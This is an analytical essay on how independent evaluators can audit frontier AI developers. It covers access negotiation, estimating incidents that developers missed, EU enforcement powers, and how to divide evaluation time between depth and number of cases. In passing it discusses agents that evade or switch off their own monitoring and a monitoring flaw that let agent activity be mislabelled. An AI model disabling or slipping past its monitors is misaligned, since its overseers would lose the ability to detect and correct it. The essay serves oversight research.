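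Wide access doesn't guarantee good coverage either. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. In his experience of security audits, a small team finds real problems in the areas it reaches, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". A team of that size therefore needs a plan for choosing what to read, even if it has access to everything.

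### What could be done about it

One remedy is to fix the terms of access before anyone knows what the data contain, so that a developer can't narrow them when the findings become awkward. But investigators don't know at the start what they will need. In the August investigation, the most useful change to the terms came halfway through, when OpenAI supplied a better set of transcripts. It therefore seems best to fix a minimum level of access and a procedure for requesting more. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on minimum conditions for such work. If other assessors do the same, readers can at least compare the conditions.

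Investigators can also draw their own samples. A random sample of all runs would supply both the uneventful cases and a rough rate. It could also help to estimate how many incidents a developer has missed, by a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose the developer's log contains 20 incidents. Investigators search the runs in their own way and find 12, of which six are already in the log. The log seems to contain about half of all incidents, so the total is roughly

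20 × 12 / 6 = 40

The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 12 incidents. The exact 95% interval for the log's coverage runs from 21% to 79%, which puts the total number of incidents between about 25 and 95. The estimate also assumes that the two searches miss different things. If both rely on similar AI monitors, they will tend to find the same obvious incidents and miss the same hidden ones. If this overlap meant that ten of the 12 were already in the log, the estimate would fall to 24, and the developer would appear to catch a larger share of incidents than it does. Investigators also cannot sample from runs that nobody recorded, and only the developer can supply the list to sample from.

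Statements about what was withheld are easier to provide. METR's Frontier Risk Report opens with the same kind of statement as the August report, covering all four companies. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR has seen the withheld passages.

Transluce will also publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This shows readers where the gaps are and makes refusing slightly embarrassing for OpenAI. But assessors can ask only for things they know exist, and the person who could tell them what to ask for may be an employee who is not on the approved list.

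All these remedies depend on the developer's consent, but legal powers don't. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents.

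These powers are much stronger than anything a nonprofit can negotiate, but their purpose is to enforce the law. Officials have to protect trade secrets, and much of what they learn may never become a case that other researchers can read. The definition of a serious incident centres on actual harm, such as death or damage to property, so it excludes many near misses. The Act is also mainly concerned with models on the European market and may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Developers also can't report incidents they never noticed.

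Lawsuits are another way to obtain internal records. If California's case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over documents about the 80 alleged incidents. But a plaintiff looks for incidents that will help it win, which is another form of selection on the outcome.

### One deep case, or the least typical one?

Restricted access gives researchers some reasons to study one case in depth. Outsiders get in rarely and briefly, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible while they are there. The evidence that only insiders can provide, such as unedited reasoning and saved checkpoints, also helps explain how an event unfolded. If two developers offer very different terms of access, comparing them may mislead more than studying either one alone.

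The case a developer opens to outsiders may be the least typical one. A company that invites assessors probably expects them to find few problems, and it may also steer them towards its best-run project.

When a company volunteers for assessment, bad findings are better evidence about other developers than good findings are. By Eckstein's reasoning about hard cases, if even a confident, cooperative company has agents that evade its monitoring, more secretive companies probably do too. A clean result doesn't generalize in the same way, since the company may have volunteered because it had no such problem.

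To judge what a case shows about other cases, researchers need to know why the developer granted access. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access after the attack on Hugging Face, when the company was under pressure to explain what had happened. This kind of selection favours severe incidents, so the attack is good evidence of what can go wrong but a poor guide to how bad a typical incident is. METR's next assignment at OpenAI is to examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, an extreme case by size. New kinds of failure are probably more likely to appear there than in smaller runs, so if METR searches thoroughly and finds little, that would be more reassuring about the smaller runs than a clean result from an average one. If METR finds many problems, outsiders will still not know whether the smaller runs share them.

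## Dividing a fixed budget between depth and number of cases

An evaluator with 60 working days and access to five frontier developers on the same terms could spend all 60 days at one developer or 12 days at each. The better plan depends on the claim the evaluator hopes to make.

In this example, getting started at a developer takes 10 days, and reading each transcript takes a tenth of a working day, or 48 minutes. Reading a long run that quickly would require help from AI tools. The evaluator scores each transcript from 0 to 10 for how badly the agent broke its instructions.

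These figures are invented, but real assessments also take work to set up. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists vetting, company computers, supervised workspaces and the time it takes to understand a developer's systems. The two visits it describes were much shorter than 60 days. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, and the Hugging Face investigators had six days at OpenAI.

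### An average across developers

If the evaluator wants the average score across developers, survey statistics has a standard answer. In *two-stage sampling*, the researcher picks some groups at random and then picks some members of each. With k developers and m transcripts from each, the variance of the estimated average is

B/k + W/(km)

where B is the variance between the developers' true averages and W is the variance among transcripts within a developer. More transcripts shrink only the second term. More developers shrink both.

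If entry to a developer costs c₁ and a transcript costs c₂, the total cost is k(c₁ + mc₂). For a fixed budget, the variance is then proportional to

(B + W/m) × (c₁ + mc₂) = Bc₁ + Wc₂ + Bc₂m + Wc₁/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

m = √[(c₁/c₂) × (W/B)]

The lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025) give the same result in different notation. If B is 1 and W is 4, a developer's average typically lies about one point from the overall mean, and a transcript's score lies about two points from its developer's average. With c₁ = 10 days and c₂ = 0.1 day, m is √(100 × 4), or 20 transcripts per developer. Each developer then takes 12 days, so there is time for five developers.

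| Developers | Transcripts at each | Transcripts in all | Variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

Studying five developers halves the standard error even though the evaluator reads a fifth as many transcripts. 500 transcripts from one developer estimate this average no more precisely than five transcripts from five different developers. The fifth developer adds little precision, so an evaluator who also wants some depth could study four, with 50 transcripts at each, and lose almost none.

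The set-up time for each developer matters most. If it rises to 28 days, the formula gives about 33 transcripts at each of 1.9 developers. In whole numbers, that is two developers with 20 transcripts each, and the standard error is 0.77. If set-up took more than 30 days, the evaluator could study only one developer. If it took five days and enough developers were willing, the evaluator could study nine and reduce the standard error to 0.37. Reading ten times as fast would lower it only from 0.49 to 0.45. Charnock and colleagues suggest contract templates and a dedicated liaison at each company to reduce the set-up work. For estimating averages, these would help more than better reading tools.

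At the other extreme, starting a new case uses none of the budget. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) analyzes this situation for prompts and responses, and finds that the best plan is to collect one response per prompt, for as many prompts as the budget allows.

*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tests this kind of formula on AI agents that search the web to answer questions. It compares two ways of planning the searches and uses about 34 million tokens on each of three designs.

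| Questions | Search attempts per question | Answers per attempt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions was the most precise, and a formula fitted to an earlier, smaller study predicted all three standard errors to within 4%. But the design with 446 questions needed 5,435 searches, while the one with 174 needed 2,128. When Ning and colleagues counted money instead of tokens, they couldn't tell which of those two was more efficient. Leaving a cost out of the budget can therefore lead evaluators to choose the wrong design.

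The evaluator also has to guess W/B, and a small pilot estimates it poorly. On one set of 48 questions, the estimated share of variance due to differences between questions fell from about 70% to 32% when Ning and colleagues used five search attempts per question instead of two. A wrong guess has a limited effect here. If W/B were actually 16, the best plan would be four developers with 50 transcripts each, but staying with five developers and 20 transcripts each would raise the standard error by only about 4%.

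The choice of population matters more. The table treats the five developers as a random sample. If the claim covers only those five, studying all of them removes the first term, since there are no other developers to generalise to, and the standard error falls from 0.49 to 0.2 with no extra work. If the claim covers all frontier developers, the calculation understates the uncertainty, because companies that admit evaluators are not a random sample.

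### Errors that every case shares

Suppose the evaluator uses the same AI model to score transcripts at every developer, and it tends to be too lenient. That error is the same everywhere, so it doesn't average out. If S is the variance of the shared error, the total becomes

S + B/k + W/(km)

and S is a floor that no number of developers can lower. It is also the reason the effective number of cases has a limit. If the scoring model is typically off by half a point, S is 0.25, and the five-developer plan has a standard error of 0.7 instead of 0.49. Even with unlimited developers, it would still be 0.5.

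The evaluator could drop the fifth developer and spend those 12 days checking the model's scores by hand. The other two terms together would rise from 0.24 to 0.30, so the swap helps if checking lowers S by more than 0.06. Reducing the typical shared error from 0.5 points to 0.43 would be enough, and that seems achievable in 12 days.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of spending a fixed number of model calls on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. One strategy asked the model each question once, always with the same prompt wording. Its error stopped falling when the questions ran out, partly because all the answers depended on that one wording. A better strategy then used the remaining calls to try other wordings.

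### Looking for a mechanism

The formula treats transcripts as interchangeable, each reducing the error slightly. That is reasonable for estimating an average but not for finding out why something happens, because a single transcript can settle that question.

Charnock and colleagues describe, for example, a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring during a visit to the company. Changing one software setting caused an agent's activity to be mislabelled, which made it much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with two days for reading at each of five developers would probably have missed a flaw like this at all five.

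The value of a piece of evidence also depends on what the researcher already believes. In the *Supplementary Materials* for *Mixing Methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs show that smoking-gun evidence changes beliefs most when the researcher starts out about 20–40% confident. In the earlier example of the invented phone number, the telling passage in the agent's log raised confidence from 30% to 84%. The same passage would raise 90% confidence only to 99%. The tenth transcript may therefore be worth much less than the first, or much more if the first nine have left two explanations equally likely.

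*Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs, 2015) proposed using Bayes' rule to combine correlations across cases with clues from within them. *Going Wide, Going Deep*, a chapter of their book *Integrated Inferences* (2023), addresses the choice between studying more cases and studying cases more closely. The researcher writes down a causal model, lists the results each design could produce, and calculates the average uncertainty that would remain under each. They then choose the design that leaves the least uncertainty for its cost.

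An example in *Going Wide, Going Deep* starts with 2,000 cases in which a suspected cause and an outcome always occur together. Applied to deleted databases, this would mean that every firm without a confirmation prompt lost data and no other firm did. But careless management might explain both the missing prompt and the loss. The estimated effect of the missing prompt is 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.15, where an effect of 1 means that the missing prompt always makes the difference.

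| Next step | Estimated effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the same data on 2,000 more firms | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Check management at 20 of the original firms, and find it unrelated to prompts and losses | 0.98 | 0.004 |
| Check the same 20, and find that careless management always goes with both | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Doubling the sample hardly helps, because more of the same data can't separate the two explanations. Looking closely at 20 firms could nearly settle which one is right, but it could also leave the researcher slightly less certain than before if carelessness and missing prompts can't be told apart.

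In Humphreys and Jacobs's simulations, the best mix of depth and number of cases depended on the question. For learning whether an effect works through a particular intermediate step, studying the original 100 cases closely was best, and adding more cases didn't help. For an average effect that works through a single chain of events, the widest design was best. When something else might explain both cause and outcome, studying 50 cases closely was about as useful as expanding the sample from 100 to 1,600, but after those 50, adding cases was more useful than studying more of them closely.

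The best design also depends on how much close study costs relative to basic data. In one simulation, three designs left similar uncertainty: 1,600 cases with no close study, 100 cases all studied closely, and 400 cases with 50 studied closely. If basic data costs one unit per case and close study adds ten, these designs cost 1,600, 1,100 and 900 units respectively. The mixed design is the cheapest when close study costs between six and 24 times as much as basic data.

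All these simulations involve at least 100 cases, far more than there are frontier developers. The simulations are therefore a better guide to dividing time among the runs at one developer than to choosing how many developers to visit.

### Surveying first, then reading closely

In *Nested Analysis as a Mixed-Method Strategy for Comparative Research* (2005), the political scientist Evan Lieberman proposed combining statistical analysis of many cases with close study of a few. In a *nested analysis*, the researcher does the statistical analysis first and uses the results to choose cases for close study. The close study can show whether a statistical relationship is plausible, suggest explanations for cases that don't fit, or expose poor measurements. The researcher can then test any new idea on the full set of cases.

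At a single developer, an evaluator could have a program score 5,000 runs and record each run's length, the agent's permissions and whether anyone was watching. The evaluator would use a statistical model to predict each run's score from those facts, then read some runs whose scores match the prediction and some whose scores are far from it.

*Taking causal heterogeneity seriously* recommends testing an existing hypothesis about a mechanism on cases where the outcome was stronger than predicted, rather than on cases that match the prediction. The mechanism is more likely to have operated where the outcome was stronger, so the researcher is less likely to reject a correct hypothesis after studying a case where the mechanism was absent. But cases chosen this way can't show how often the mechanism operates.

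Harbers and Ingram (2017), in *Geo-Nested Analysis*, point out that the statistical stage assumes independent cases. If agents had shared a message board, the statistical model would treat hundreds of connected runs as separate evidence and could direct the evaluator to the wrong ones.

A nested analysis that surveyed all five developers from the inside would use 50 of the 60 days on entry alone. The developers could instead run the evaluator's scoring program themselves and send the totals, which would leave most of the 60 days for one or two visits. The evaluator would then have to trust the totals from the developers they didn't visit.

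### Four claims about the same five developers

Suppose the evaluator is studying agents that switch off the monitoring of their own activity. The evaluator would need a different plan for each of four claims about this behaviour.

| Claim | Plan for the 60 days | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can do this | Search for an instance at two developers | A strong lead at one developer |
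| A particular condition causes it | Nested analysis at one developer where it has happened | The condition is the same throughout that company |
| It happens in a certain share of runs | 20 random transcripts at each of five developers | Higher entry costs, or a very rare behaviour |
| Developer A has more of it than developer B | 200 transcripts at each of the two, from similar tasks | Unequal access, or a claim about all five |

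To show that the behaviour is possible, the evaluator should search where an instance seems most likely. Suppose each developer independently has a 40% chance of having one, and each day of searching has a 5% chance of finding it if it exists. Searching for 50 days at one developer succeeds 37% of the time, compared with 45% for 20 days at each of two developers and 18% for two days at each of five. If a tip raises the chance at one developer to 80%, searching only there succeeds 74% of the time, compared with 64% for dividing the days between it and another developer. An evaluator who finds an instance early can spend the remaining days on one of the other claims.

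To find the cause, the evaluator could spend 10 days on entry and perhaps 10 on automatic scoring, leaving 40 for close work. That work could include process tracing on the runs where agents switched off monitoring, comparing them with similar runs where agents didn't, and, if the developer allows it, restarting some runs with the suspected condition removed. These methods can't test a condition that never varies inside the company, such as a training method it uses for every model. For that, the evaluator would need a second developer where that condition differs, even though entry there would take another 10 days.

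The two-stage formula also applies to estimating how common the behaviour is, with the share of runs that show it in place of the score. However, it estimates the share at the average developer. The share of all runs could be very different if one company runs ten times as many agents as the others, so to estimate that, the evaluator should weight each developer's result by its number of runs. For a very rare behaviour, 100 transcripts are far too few. If it occurs in one run out of 1,000, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the 100 would show it. The evaluator would have to screen many thousands of runs automatically, read the flagged ones, and read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the screening missed.

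Differences between developers add error to an estimate of the average, but the last claim is about those differences, so B drops out of the calculation. The variance of the estimated gap between two developers is 2W/m. On the original scoring scale, 200 transcripts from each developer give a standard error of 0.2 points, compared with 0.63 for any pair in the five-developer plan. An evaluator would clearly detect a real gap of one point with the first design but could easily miss it with the second. Extra transcripts wouldn't correct for unequal access, so the evaluator would still have to compare only the kinds of work they could see at both companies.
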